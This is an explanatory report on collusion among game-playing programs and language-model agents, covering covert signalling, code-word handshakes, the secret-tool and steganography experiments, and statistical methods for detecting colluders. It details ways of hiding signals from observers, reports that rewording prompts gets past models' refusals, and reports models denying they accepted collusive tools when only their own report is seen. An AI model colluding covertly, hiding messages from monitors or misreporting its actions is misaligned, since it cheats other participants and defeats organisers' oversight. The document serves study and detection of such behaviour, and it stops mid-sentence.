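A covert channel of this kind can carry more information when players have more acceptable moves. A choice among *n* moves can carry log₂ *n* bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. In noughts and crosses, all nine opening moves lead to a draw if both sides play perfectly afterwards, so the first move can carry log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, without weakening the player's position.

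Ritchey and Rego (2013), in *Covert Channels in Combinatorial Games*, measured how many bits a player can hide in a whole game of noughts and crosses. They assumed an observer who treats certain moves as suspicious, and tried three rules for what counts as suspicious:

| What the observer treats as suspicious | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Stupid moves | 7.5 bits | 6.7 bits |
| Any move that isn't optimal | 7.5 bits | 4.3 bits |
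| A level of play outside set bounds | 7.6 bits | 5.4 bits |

Under the strictest rule, the second player can still send 4.3 bits, enough to choose one of about 20 messages. Ritchey and Rego conclude that an observer can't close the channel even by requiring perfect play. That rule would prevent messages only in a game with a single best move at every turn.

A helper needs only one bit, which tells it whether its opponent is a partner. The remaining bits make it less likely that an outsider will match the expected moves by chance. With 4.3 bits, an outsider playing at random would match them about once in 20 games, and with 7.5 bits about once in 180. The 960 sequences in Connect-4 correspond to 9.9 bits. Larger games offer more choices, and ordinary text offers far more.

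These figures measure how much a player can hide from a fixed rule. An observer who knows how people normally play could detect more. Ritchey (2015) measured the capacity of several classic games and found that existing detection methods couldn't reliably spot the channels, but that methods designed for the purpose were more accurate. Hiding the channels and detecting them both depended on an accurate model of normal play.

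### A leader and its helpers

In the prisoner's dilemma, helpers can benefit a partner and harm outsiders at the same time. Two players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect, and they score as follows:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3 points each | Player 1 gets 0, player 2 gets 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | Player 1 gets 5, player 2 gets 0 | 1 point each |

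Defecting always scores more in a single round. But over many rounds, two players who keep cooperating each get 3 points per round, compared with 1 if they both keep defecting. Tit-for-tat won the original tournaments between programs, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

Researchers recreated these tournaments in 2004 and 2005. They allowed several programs per entrant and added a version with noise, which sometimes reversed the move a program had chosen. *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) describes the University of Southampton teams that won the noisy version in both years.

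When two copies of tit-for-tat play each other in a noisy game, one accidental defection sets off a long series of retaliations. Programs that recognise each other can avoid this by ignoring accidental defections and continuing to cooperate.

The Southampton team had one leader and a number of ordinary members, which are called helpers here to match the Connect-4 example. Once the opening moves are over, they play like this:

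| | Against the leader | Against a helper | Against an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates twice, then plays tit-for-tat |
| **Helper** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |

The leader meets itself because every program in the tournament also played a copy of itself. Without noise, a leader that defected while a helper cooperated for all 200 rounds would get 1,000 points. An outsider can get at most 200 from a helper that always defects. Each helper can therefore put the leader up to 800 points ahead of an outsider, not counting points lost in the opening moves.

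### Code words in a noisy game

The programs recognise one another by a *code word*, a prearranged sequence of moves that each of them plays at the start of every game, whatever the opponent does. The leader and the helpers use different code words. An outsider that learned only the helpers' code word could get them to cooperate, but they would switch to defection once it tried to exploit them.

If a code word is *L* moves long, there are 2^*L* possible sequences, and two of them belong to the team. Averaged over all possible choices of code words, the chance of telling an outsider from a partner is:

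Discrimination = 1 − 2/2^*L*

Two partners recognise each other only if both play their code words without an error. With a probability *γ* that any given move goes wrong, all 2*L* moves come out right with probability:

Recognition = (1 − *γ*)^(2*L*)

Rogers and colleagues used *γ* = 0.1 in their simulations. With three-move code words, discrimination is 1 − 2/8, or 0.750, and recognition is 0.9⁶, or 0.531, so helpers would mistake a quarter of outsiders for partners and fail to recognise nearly half of their partners.

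Lengthening the code word to seven moves raises discrimination to 0.984 but lowers recognition to 0.229. The signal also uses up rounds in which the leader could be exploiting its helpers. In simulations, the best code word length for the leader was about seven moves without noise, but three with noise.

Engineers face the same problem when they send data over an unreliable line, and they solve it with error-correcting codes. Such a code uses only sequences that differ from one another in many places, so a receiver can still tell which one was sent after a few errors. The best code that Rogers and colleagues tried, a [15,5] BCH code, turns five bits into a sequence of 15 moves. Any two of its 32 valid sequences differ in at least seven places, so a sequence with three errors is still closer to the original than to any other valid sequence.

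There are 32 possible code words, so discrimination is 1 − 2/32, or 0.937. A 15-move sequence has at most three errors with probability 0.944. Both partners' sequences must stay within that limit, so recognition is 0.944², or 0.892. Without error correction, both sequences would have to be free of errors, and partners would recognise each other only about 4% of the time.

| Code | Opening moves | Discrimination | Recognition |
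|---|---|---|---|
| Plain code word | 3 | 0.750 | 0.531 |
| Hamming code, corrects one error | 7 | 0.875 | 0.723 |
| [15,5] BCH code, corrects three errors | 15 | 0.937 | 0.892 |

The longer signal uses 15 of the 200 rounds, but in the noisy simulations, the benefit of better recognition outweighed the loss of those rounds.

### What a few helpers achieved in simulations

Rogers and colleagues tested the team against 18 programs from earlier research. Without a team in the tournament, tit-for-tat came sixth among these programs in the noisy game. The leader played tit-for-tat against outsiders, so its normal play was not especially good.

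The next table gives average points per round with 10% noise, then the share of 500 simulated tournaments that a team member won at three noise levels. A team of two has a leader and one helper.

| Team size | Leader | Best outsider | Wins, no noise | Wins, 10% noise | Wins, 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.344 | 2.347 | 0% | 48% | 36% |
| 3 | 2.427 | 2.298 | 36% | 86% | 69% |
| 4 | 2.503 | 2.256 | 83% | 92% | 87% |
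| 5 | 2.568 | 2.218 | 90% | 96% | 93% |

These win rates come from the paper's tables, which differ from its text. For a team of two, the text gives 3.4% without noise and 70.2% with 20% noise, but the table gives 0% and 36%. The table is probably more reliable, because its figures for 10% noise also appear in a separate comparison of tournament formats.

With two helpers, the team made up three of the 21 programs. It won 86% of tournaments with 10% noise but only 36% of those without noise. Noise makes it harder for the team's programs to recognise each other, but it does more harm to honest programs that depend on sustained cooperation with one another.

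In the noisy game, all four helpers in a team of five also finished ahead of every outsider, with about 2.29 points per round. A helper gets nothing when the leader exploits it but about 3 points per round with every other helper, while outsiders get only about 1 from any helper. An organiser looking for suspiciously low scores would not have found these helpers, and eliminating the lowest scorers would not reliably remove them.

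### The tournaments of 2004 and 2005

Entries were unlimited in 2004, and the Southampton researchers entered four teams of 28 programs, all using the seven-move Hamming code. In the noisy tournament, their best leader scored 13% more than the best competitor from outside the group.

*Wired* reported 60 Southampton programs, a figure that *Rumors of Tit-for-Tat's Death Greatly Exaggerated* (2004) quotes. But Slany and Kienreich, who entered their own teams, count 112 Southampton programs out of the tournament's 223 in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. That matches four teams of 28, so the press figure is probably wrong. Slightly more than half of the programs therefore came from one research group.

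The 2005 rules limited each institution to 20 programs. The Southampton group entered a single team with the 15-move BCH code and won the noisy tournament again, this time by 5%. Its closest competitor was the leader of another team.

In *An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance* (2006), Au, a rival entrant, checked how much the helpers mattered to the 2005 result. Au identified three teams among the 165 programs, each with one leader and 19 helpers. The Southampton leader averaged 433.8 points per game, the second team's leader 414.1, and Au's own program, the best without helpers, 408.0.

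Au then removed the same number of randomly chosen helpers from each team and recalculated the averages. Each pair of programs plays a separate game, so leaving out a helper's games gives a good estimate of the results without it. For each helper removed per team, Au's program gained about 3.9 points per game and the Southampton leader gained 0.33. After nine or ten removals per team, Au's program was in first place. The Southampton leader therefore needed more than about half of its helpers to win.

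Au had also entered 20 programs, but they cooperated with many outsiders and did not sacrifice themselves for a leader. When Au removed most of them from the calculation, most other programs' averages fell, whereas removing the teams' helpers raised outsiders' averages. A large number of entries from one operator therefore shows joint control, but not necessarily harm to other entrants.

### How many helpers a leader needs

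Slany and Kienreich worked out how many helpers can make up for a leader's weaker play. Suppose there are *n* programs, of which *m* are helpers. Against programs other than the helpers, the leader averages *B* points per round, while the best outsider averages *A*, which is higher. The leader gets 5 points per round from each helper, and the outsider gets 1. Ignoring noise and the cost of recognition, their totals per round are:

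Leader = *B*(*n* − *m*) + 5*m*

Outsider = *A*(*n* − *m*) + *m*

The leader comes out ahead if *m*/*n* is greater than (*A* − *B*)/(4 + *A* − *B*). For example, if the best outsider averages 3 and the leader 2.5, the threshold is 0.5/4.5, or about 11%, so 12 helpers would be enough in a tournament with 100 programs.

If the helpers instead treat outsiders fairly and sacrifice themselves only to the leader, an outsider averages *A* against everyone, and the required share becomes (*A* − *B*)/(5 − *B*), which is 20% in the same example. Harming outsiders supplies almost half of each helper's contribution in this example (2 of 4.5 points per round) and considerably reduces the number of seats the operator needs to win.

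An operator with enough seats can win even with a poor leader. For the 2004 tournament, Slany and Kienreich submitted a leader called Emperor and more than 10,000 clones to serve as helpers, but the organisers admitted only one clone. Slany and Kienreich calculated from the published scores that 100 extra helpers would have roughly doubled their best leader's total, from 96,291 to 196,291 points, and put it 43% ahead of Southampton. This estimate leaves out the few points lost during recognition.

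### Repeating the handshake

If a helper checks for a code word only at the start of the game, an outsider that happens to play the right moves can exploit it for the rest of the game. Slany and Kienreich reduced this risk in their CosaNostra team by repeating the exchange throughout the game. They call the leader Godfather and the helpers Hitmen.

The exchange starts in the first round, when the Godfather cooperates and the Hitman defects. The Godfather's next two moves, chosen at random, signal whether the next exchange will come after 5, 12, 16 or 23 rounds. Until then, the Godfather defects and the Hitman cooperates. If either program sees a move that doesn't fit the pattern, it stops treating its opponent as a partner. The Hitman then defects for the rest of the game, and the Godfather switches to a variant of tit-for-tat.

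An outsider would have to match this changing pattern repeatedly to keep exploiting a Hitman. The Godfather scores 5 to 9 points less per exchange than it would by defecting against a cooperating Hitman the whole time. If the four intervals are equally common, the loss is about 8% of the maximum, similar to the share of the game that Southampton's 15-move signal takes up.

The pattern works well only without noise. A cycle lasts 17 rounds on average, and if each move has a 10% chance of going wrong, both programs get through a cycle without an error less than 3% of the time. The tournament results fit this calculation. In 2005, the Godfather won the noise-free tournament with about 20 Hitmen, but it isn't among the 25 best programs that Au lists for the noisy one. The Southampton leader won the noisy tournament with about the same number of helpers and a code that could tolerate errors.

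### A team that hid its connection

Slany and Kienreich also tested whether they could enter partner programs without the organisers noticing. They invented a Romanian student called Constantin Ionescu, opened a free email account hosted in Romania, and put deliberate typing errors in his entry message. The programs entered in his name, Lord and Peon, cooperated with the CosaNostra team, though not perfectly. Lord came fifth out of 192 programs in the noise-free tournament of 2005, and the organisers apparently never noticed the connection.

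This is good evidence that the organisers didn't check identities carefully, but weaker evidence that the programs' play was hard to detect, because Slany and Kienreich don't report that anyone searched the games for a hidden team. They suggest that programs could hide better by adding random moves to their games with partners, but they didn't measure how much this would help or how many points the programs would lose.

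Their own attempt to find colluders shows how easily an investigator can accuse the wrong person. One of the 2005 tournaments allowed only one program per entrant, and their program came a close second to one called APavlov. Two low-ranked programs had kept cooperating with APavlov while it defected against them, but had not done the same for tit-for-tat. They looked like helpers that had recognised APavlov as their leader by its opening moves.

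But the same two programs had also started cooperating with Slany and Kienreich's own entry while it defected, which the two researchers knew they had not arranged. They concluded that APavlov was probably innocent too. APavlov and their entry both sometimes cooperate to repair a breakdown in cooperation, and these moves had apparently triggered an exploitable response by chance. A short sequence of moves followed by a sacrifice can therefore look like a code word and still be a coincidence.

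Slany and Kienreich go further and prove that no method can determine, for every pair of programs, whether one will eventually cooperate while the other defects in a specified stretch of moves. Their proof relies on programs that may run forever without producing those moves. In a tournament, organisers can set a time limit and a fixed number of rounds. If the programs don't use random numbers, the organisers can then find out how any two will play by running them against each other. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out detection in an ordinary tournament, although a sacrifice found this way could still be accidental.

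## Collusion among language-model agents

The Cambridge and Southampton researchers had to program every step of their agents' collusion, from the signal to the deliberate loss. An operator whose players are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can put the plan in the prompt, the text a model receives before it responds. A single sentence such as "never challenge Luke" may be enough. The agents can then fill in the details themselves, and discuss them if they can communicate. But they are less dependable than a program written to collude. A model may refuse the instruction, agree to a plan and then make a move that doesn't fit it, or collude when its operator never asked it to.

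Experiments on collusion among language-model agents test different things depending on what the researchers give the agents. Telling agents to collude tests whether they can. Offering them a means, such as a private channel, tests whether they will use it against others. Giving them neither an instruction nor a means tests whether they collude on their own. An operator who wants to cheat controls the prompts and can instruct the agents to collude, so the first kind of experiment is the most relevant to that case. The other two matter more to an operator who enters several agents honestly and could end up with a colluding team by accident.

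### Two games with secret tools

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents a way to collude in two four-player games.

In Liar's Bar, a bluffing card game, each player starts a round with two copies of the round's target card, two other cards and a joker, which counts as a target. A player lays down one to three cards face down and claims they are all targets. Only the next player can challenge the claim. Whoever loses the challenge pulls the trigger of an imaginary revolver with one bullet in six chambers, and the game continues until one player is left. Players score points for surviving, for judging claims correctly and for getting rid of their cards.

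In Cleanup, players move around a grid and collect apples, worth one point each. Apples stop growing if too much pollution builds up in the river, but a player earns nothing for cleaning it. Players can also "zap" a neighbour, who then can't move or collect apples for five steps.

The researchers offered agents two tools: a secret channel, which lets two partners exchange private messages, and a secret hint, which gives both partners advice on the current game. In Liar's Bar, the advice is to challenge the other players and not each other, even when they suspect a bluff. Agents that accept the hint are therefore following an instruction to collude from then on, whereas agents with the channel have to come up with a plan themselves.

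The standard offer states that the tool is secret and unfair to the other players. An agent can refuse without a penalty. If it accepts, it names a partner, and the tool works only if the partner also agrees. This is closer to an alliance between separately owned agents than to a single operator's team, where the operator doesn't need the agents' consent. The findings on how readily the models take up a means of colluding, and what they do with it, still apply to a single operator.

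### How the wording changes the answer

Ten of the twelve models in the main experiment accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, and the other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every time. The four smallest models accepted all 4,000 offers. Even when it accepted, GPT-4.1 mentioned an unfair advantage in 90% of its explanations, about as often as Claude did when explaining its refusals.

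Many of the accepted offers did not lead to an alliance because the chosen partner refused. When GPT-4.1 accepted the hint, it chose Claude 97% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 95% of the time. Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's hint offers and 5% of DeepSeek-R1's led to an alliance. A single operator would avoid this problem by filling its seats with models that accept invitations.

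When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the hint 14% of the time, down from 100%, but still always accepted the channel. The eight models with publicly available weights answered as before.

The two models that had refused gave different answers when the researchers described the same tools neutrally. Four newer models also accepted more often, except any that already accepted every offer. The table shows the percentage of offers each model accepted.

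| Model | Channel, described as unfair | Channel, neutral | Hint, described as unfair | Hint, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 58 | 0 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 100 | 68 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 100 | 28 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The neutral wording omits the warning that the tool is unfair, the talk of fighting and eliminating other players, and the references to the game's designer. With only the warning removed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused both tools, while Qwen2.5-72B refused the channel but accepted the hint 86% of the time. Removing the warning therefore explains only part of the change.

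Zeng and Rudzicz think the models that refused were reacting to cues in the tool's description rather than to what the tool does. Their control experiments suggest that acceptance is just as sensitive to wording. Qwen2.5-72B always accepted fair tools that were open to every player when the offer stressed their fairness, but never accepted similar tools described neutrally. These percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a model would behave in a real tournament, but they do suggest that an operator could easily get past a refusal by rewording the prompt until the model agrees.

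The researchers also asked the four newer models whether they had accepted a tool. In 72 of 456 follow-ups about the collusive tools, the model denied accepting the tool, and in 65 of those 72 it had also chosen to keep it. Nearly all the denials came when the prompt said that the observer would see only the model's own report. In that situation, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied accepting a collusive tool, but it usually denied accepting fair tools too. An organiser who wants to know whether an agent used a private channel should check the system's records instead of asking the agent.

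### What the partners did with the tools

Zeng and Rudzicz tested the effect on play only with four small models. For each tool, they ran three 50-game series of Liar's Bar and three 20-game series of Cleanup, and introduced the tool partway through. The table gives average points per game.

| Game and tool | Partners before | Partners after | Other players before | Other players after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
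| Liar's Bar, channel | 10.33 | 31.80 | 2.99 | 3.06 |
| Liar's Bar, hint | 11.88 | 21.89 | 2.36 | 3.08 |
| Cleanup, channel | 6.79 | 5.87 | 5.54 | 0.32 |
| Cleanup, hint | 6.35 | 6.61 | 6.19 | 0.06 |

In Liar's Bar, the partners' scores rose sharply while the other players' scores hardly changed. In Cleanup, the other players lost almost everything, but the partners gained little or nothing. The partners moved further ahead of the others in both games, which matters if the prize depends on rank. Zeng and Rudzicz argue that the other players in Liar's Bar were worse off with the channel in use, because the same two models averaged 3.89 in games without tools. But this comparison doesn't establish a loss, because those models were already averaging only 2.99 before the partners got the channel.

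The partners exchanged 1,869 messages over the channel in 31 games of Liar's Bar. A search for typical phrases found that about 80% revealed the sender's cards, 74% promised not to challenge the partner and 74% named an opponent to attack. Nobody had told the agents to make these promises. The partners' challenge rate fell from 98% to 31%, while they bluffed only slightly more often.

Some of the gain in points may not have required a partner at all. A player gets 2 points for challenging a bluff, loses 1 for challenging an honest play and surviving, and gets 2 for letting an honest play pass. If the previous player bluffs with probability *b*, the average results are:

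Challenge = 2*b* − (1 − *b*) = 3*b* − 1

Let it pass = 2(1 − *b*)

Ignoring the effects of eliminations, letting the play pass is better whenever *b* is below 0.6. The partners bluffed about half the time and the others about 60% of the time, so a player who challenged nearly everything was probably losing points. A promise not to challenge would have corrected this mistake even if the partners had shared no information.

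In Cleanup, the partners with the channel zapped as often as before, in about 65% of their actions. The other two players almost stopped cleaning and zapping, probably because the partners stopped zapping each other and kept those two frozen for most of the game.

### Planning to collude and failing to do it

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies collusion in cooperative tasks. Collusion here means that some members of a team pursue their own goal at the team's expense. The tasks have no opponents, so the results apply to competitive games only as evidence of how language models coordinate in private and whether they carry out their plans.

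In one task, each agent represents a software engineer and can claim one job from a shared list. The team scores higher for completing many jobs, especially urgent ones. It scores lower if an agent takes a job that doesn't suit its skills or if two agents claim the same job. The other tasks involve scheduling meetings, and moving patients and supplies through hospitals.

Since the team has a known score, Nakamura and colleagues can calculate how much it loses. If *F*(*x*) is the team's score for the joint choice *x*, and *x*\* is the best joint choice, the loss (called regret) is:

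Regret = *F*(*x*\*) − *F*(*x*)

When the best choice is unknown, the team's result under normal conditions can serve as the reference.

A team can also lose points through incompetence, so the researchers use a second measure to see who benefits. Each agent's own regret is the extra reward it could have got if it alone had changed its choice. The *coalition advantage* is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the partners. If the others each missed out on 4 points and each partner missed out on 1, the coalition advantage is 3. The researchers also had another language model rate the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

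In the secret-channel test, the researchers picked two agents at random and gave them a private channel as well as the public one. They didn't change the task or suggest any use for the channel. They compared 19 models with and without it in the same ten set-ups. The collusion rating rose by an average of 0.51, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. The coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but its interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the test found no reliable effect on what the agents did. The coalition advantage was higher with the channel in 11 of the 19 models, close to what chance would produce.

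Even the increase in the rating is hard to interpret. In one example message from Nakamura and colleagues, an agent claims a job that suits it and asks its partner not to duplicate it, which could be ordinary teamwork. The test also can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more opportunity to talk. The researchers later ran one model, GPT-4.1 mini, in 50 set-ups, and its coalition advantage did rise significantly. But they treat this result as exploratory because they chose the model for its large increase in the first test.

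Agents colluded more clearly when told to maximise their joint reward. In 15 of 19 models, the coalition advantage was higher than in the runs without a secret channel, and in 15 the collusion rating rose by at least a full point. Yet agents often planned to collude in their messages and then chose actions that didn't benefit them, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Agents running on Kimi K2, for example, gained no clear advantage even when they could choose their jobs first. They had better choices but didn't take them. With this model, a simple instruction to maximise the partners' reward worked better than instructions that encouraged deception and manipulation.

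Organisers of a game who found such messages would have good evidence of an attempt to collude, but they would need the record of moves to find out whether the attempt harmed anyone. An operator who gives two agents the right instructions also can't be sure that they will follow them well enough to profit.

Reading the private messages can also reduce collusion. Nakamura and colleagues had a monitoring model read the secret channel and report any private deal on the public channel. In 40 set-ups with agents told to collude, this reduced the average coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. Organisers can use this method only if they can read the channel the agents use.

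### Agents with no instruction and no private channel

There is little evidence about how language models behave when they are given neither an instruction nor a means to collude. In the Liar's Bar games without tools, the two models that were partners in other games kept challenging about 96% of plays, and their scores barely changed over 50 games, so they don't seem to have formed an alliance. But the models were small, and the games were run as a comparison for the secret tools, not to look for subtle cooperation. They provide little evidence about what more capable models would do over a long tournament.

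METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents run by OpenAI had coordinated during a test without being asked to, although the test was not a game against other players.

### How copies of one model could coordinate in silence

Two copies of a language model may make matching choices without communicating, because they respond to the same prompt in the same way. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, then picks one. At a temperature setting of zero, it always picks the most probable one, so identical prompts usually produce identical answers. At higher temperatures the answers vary, but some are still more likely than others.

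Suppose two copies at a Risk board have to choose the same neighbour to attack and can't communicate. If each copy picks neighbour *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, independently of the other, they match with probability:

Match = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃²

If two agents running on the same model choose independently among three equally likely targets, they pick the same one a third of the time. If the model picks one target 80% of the time and each of the others 10%, they match 66% of the time.

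Such preferences can be strong. In the secret-tools experiment, when GPT-4.1 accepted the hint, it chose Claude 97% of the time, even though the researchers shuffled the list of candidates for each offer. Two copies that each accepted the same offer would therefore name the same partner at least 94% of the time (0.97²). Zeng and Rudzicz didn't test copies this way, so this figure is a calculation from their results.

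The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people who coordinate without talking often pick an option that stands out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs, called a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to language models. Copies of one model have an advantage here, because whatever stands out to one is likely to stand out to the others.

In a real game, the copies usually hold different cards or are in different positions, so their prompts differ and their choices may too. An outsider with access to the same model might also predict which choice it favours. The operator can avoid both problems by giving its agents a joint plan and shared randomness beforehand. Silent matching is more of a concern for organisers, because several honest entrants may use the same popular model. Their agents could then keep attacking the same player without any agreement.

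### Hidden signals in ordinary text

Games with a chat function give agents another covert channel, because agents can hide a message inside an innocent-looking one, a method called steganography. Language models can do this by choosing among words that would fit at a given point in a sentence, much as the Connect-4 programs chose among safe columns. If the sender and receiver share a secret key and run the same model, the key can determine which word stands for 0 and which for 1. The receiver reconstructs the options at each point and reads off the bits.

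A poker player's two cards can be any of 1,326 combinations. Eleven choices between two words can encode any of 2¹¹, or 2,048, messages, so an agent could reveal its hand to a partner in a few harmless-looking sentences about the weather. An operator can build the code into the software around the model, so the model doesn't have to invent it.

By 2019, researchers had shown that language models can be trained to hide recoverable messages in text. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) applied this technique, called steganography, to groups of agents and demonstrated covert collusion. In later work, researchers trained models to hide messages from an overseer or gave them a code, such as one based on synonyms. *For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026) tested whether two copies of a model can hide messages without such training or a supplied code.

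In their experiment, one copy is given two words, told which is the target, and asked to describe each word. A second copy, which has no access to the first one's reasoning, reads the descriptions and has to name the target. Both copies receive the rules but no code. The researchers run each pair twice, once with each word as the target, and count a success only if the second copy is right both times. Guessing at random would succeed 25% of the time, while a copy that always picks the same word would never succeed.

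In a second version, the researchers told the writer to avoid signals that an uninformed reader would notice. A small model then checked the descriptions for obvious hints. The table gives success rates over 300 word pairs.

| Model | No restrictions | Told to hide the signal | Obvious hints count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 65% | 64% |
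| gpt-oss-120b | 96% | 54% | 39% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 97% | 39% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80% | 39% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 24% | 23% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69% | 9% | 5% |

The high scores in the first column are unremarkable, because many writers stated which word was the target. Once they had to hide the signal, only Gemini 3.1 Pro remained reliable. One way to hide it is an acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences spell out "target". The inspecting model looked only for hints that a casual reader would notice, so the 92% doesn't mean Gemini's signals would escape a reader searching for a code. The low scores may understate what the other models can do, since the researchers limited the length of the writer's output, including its reasoning, and counted unfinished answers as failures.

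Shirnin and Kudelya also found that models coordinated better with copies of themselves than with models from other families. This is some of the most direct evidence that copies have an advantage, but the agents knew they had a partner and were trying to help it. An agent in a tournament would first have to work out which opponent, if any, was a copy. None of these experiments tested whether language models can recognize a copy from ordinary play, or whether they would then help it without instructions from their operator.

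## Finding collusion in records of play

Organisers usually have a complete record of a game, including the cards that players folded without showing. They can search it for players who help each other more than honest players would, and for players whose choices are linked in ways that the public state of the game doesn't explain. Neither search requires access to the programs, so organisers can use both even on a poker site where every program runs on its owner's machine.

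### Crediting each action to a player

Colluders can use many tricks, such as raising to push an outsider out of a hand or folding a good hand to a partner. In *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013) look for what these tricks have in common, a benefit to the pair at the other players' expense. Organisers who use this approach don't need a list of known tricks.

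The method requires a *value function*, an estimate of how much each player will win on average from any point in a hand. The researchers calculate it by assuming that everybody plays the rest of the hand with the same fixed, honest strategy. The estimates change whenever somebody acts, and the method credits each change to the player who acted.

All the numbers in the following example are invented. Before Ben's turn, the value function gives Ann +4 chips, Ben −1 and Cas −3. Ben has a weak hand but raises anyway, and the estimates change to +10, −3 and −7. His raise was worth +6 to Ann, −2 to himself and −4 to Cas. In general, if *V*ⱼ is player *j*'s estimated winnings, the effect of player *k* on player *j* over a whole hand is:

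*C*(*j*, *k*) = sum over *k*'s actions of [ *V*ⱼ(after the action) − *V*ⱼ(before it) ]

A *collusion table* lists these effects for all the players. If the raise was Ben's only action, the table for the invented hand might look like this:

| Effect on (invented numbers) | Ann's actions | Ben's actions | Cas's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +1 | +6 | −1 |
| Ben | +5 | −2 | 0 |
| Cas | −6 | −4 | +1 |

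Each column adds up to zero, because a player can help one person only at the expense of the others. New cards change the estimates too, but the method records those changes separately as luck, so a good card for Ann doesn't count as help from Ben.

Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling turn the table into a score for each pair in two ways. The *total impact* adds up the four cells that show what the two players did for themselves and each other:

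Total impact (Ann, Ben) = 1 + 6 + 5 − 2 = 10

The *marginal impact* compares what each did for the other with what it did, on average, for everyone else. Here, the only other player is Cas:

Marginal impact (Ann, Ben) = [5 − (−6)] + [6 − (−4)] = 21

As a pair, Ann and Cas score −5 and −12 on the two measures, and Ben and Cas score −5 and −9, so Ann and Ben stand out on both. A single hand can't prove collusion, because honest players also make mistakes that help another player. The method therefore averages the scores over a very large number of hands.

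### Poker programs that learned to collude

The researchers knew of no suitable record of human games with known colluders, so they built colluding programs for a three-player version of hold'em with two betting rounds. They used an algorithm called counterfactual regret minimisation, which plays against itself many times and gradually shifts towards the choices that would have done better. To produce colluders, they changed what each partner was trying to maximise:

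Partner's goal = own winnings + *λ* × the other partner's winnings

The partners saw only their own cards and colluded entirely through their bets. The researchers expect the method would also catch programs that share cards, but they didn't test this.

Mazrooei (2012), in *Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, the thesis behind the paper, tried several values of *λ*. She measured what the pair won together from an honest player in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets. The pair won 4 per hand with *λ* = 0.3, 10 with 0.5, 59 with 0.9 and 53 with 0.99. The last value is lower because partners who care equally about both seats have no reason to play sensibly once the outsider has folded. The researchers chose 0.9. (The 2013 paper gives the advantage at 0.9 as 53.08, which is the thesis's figure for 0.99, so one of the two probably contains a slip.)

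The test population had a strong and a weak version of each of seven types of program. Two types were colluding partners, each of which played honestly when the other was absent. The other five were an honest player, a player that defended itself when it met the colluding pair, a player that always played defensively, and two "accidental colluders". One accidental colluder always favoured the player on its right, whoever that was, and the other always favoured the player on its left. The researchers included these two types to imitate poor players who look like colluders.

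Every possible group of three among the 14 programs played a million hands, 364 million in all. Only two of the 91 possible pairs colluded on purpose. The table shows where those two pairs ranked with a value function based on a strong strategy, with one based on a cruder strategy, and with the cruder one again but only a tenth of the hands.

| Value function and record | Score | Rank of strong colluders | Rank of weak colluders |
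|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, 1,000,000 hands per group | Total impact | 1 | 2 |
| Strong, 1,000,000 hands per group | Marginal impact | 2 | 3 |
| Cruder, 1,000,000 hands per group | Total impact | 1 | 4 |
| Cruder, 1,000,000 hands per group | Marginal impact | 2 | 3 |
| Cruder, 100,000 hands per group | Total impact | 1 | 4 |
| Cruder, 100,000 hands per group | Marginal impact | 1 | 3 |

Detecting the weak colluders is the more impressive result, because their winnings didn't reveal them. When Mazrooei ranked pairs by the money they won in games together, the strong colluders came first, but the weak ones came eleventh, behind nine pairs of strong programs that weren't colluding with each other.

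The other pairs near the top were accidental colluders. With the full record, two programs that each favoured whoever sat on their right had the highest marginal impact. An investigator could clear such a pair by changing the seating and checking whether each program now favours its new right-hand neighbour instead of its earlier partner.

### How much depends on the value function

The method works only if the value function reflects how honest players play. Mazrooei first tried a much simpler function, which assumed that everybody would call for the rest of the hand. With this function, in a match between the two strong colluders and an honest player, the total impact score ranked one colluder and the honest player as the most suspicious pair.

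She also had three copies of the same honest strategy play a million hands. With the simple value function, the cells of the collusion table ranged from −359 to +572 thousandths of a big blind. With a value function based on a trained strategy, every cell was within about 1.5 thousandths of zero. So the method doesn't flag copies of a program as colluders just because they play alike, as long as the value function fits them.

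The successful value functions fit the players unusually well in these experiments because both came from the same algorithm. People and language models make different mistakes, which would appear in the table as large effects on other players. The ranking of the two colluding pairs is good evidence that the idea works, but little evidence of how many honest people the method would flag on a real poker site.

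### Choices that move together

Organisers can also look for a link between two players' choices without working out who benefits. The usual measure is *mutual information*, which is how much one player's choice reveals about the other's. If *p*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that the first player chooses *x* and the second chooses *y*, then:

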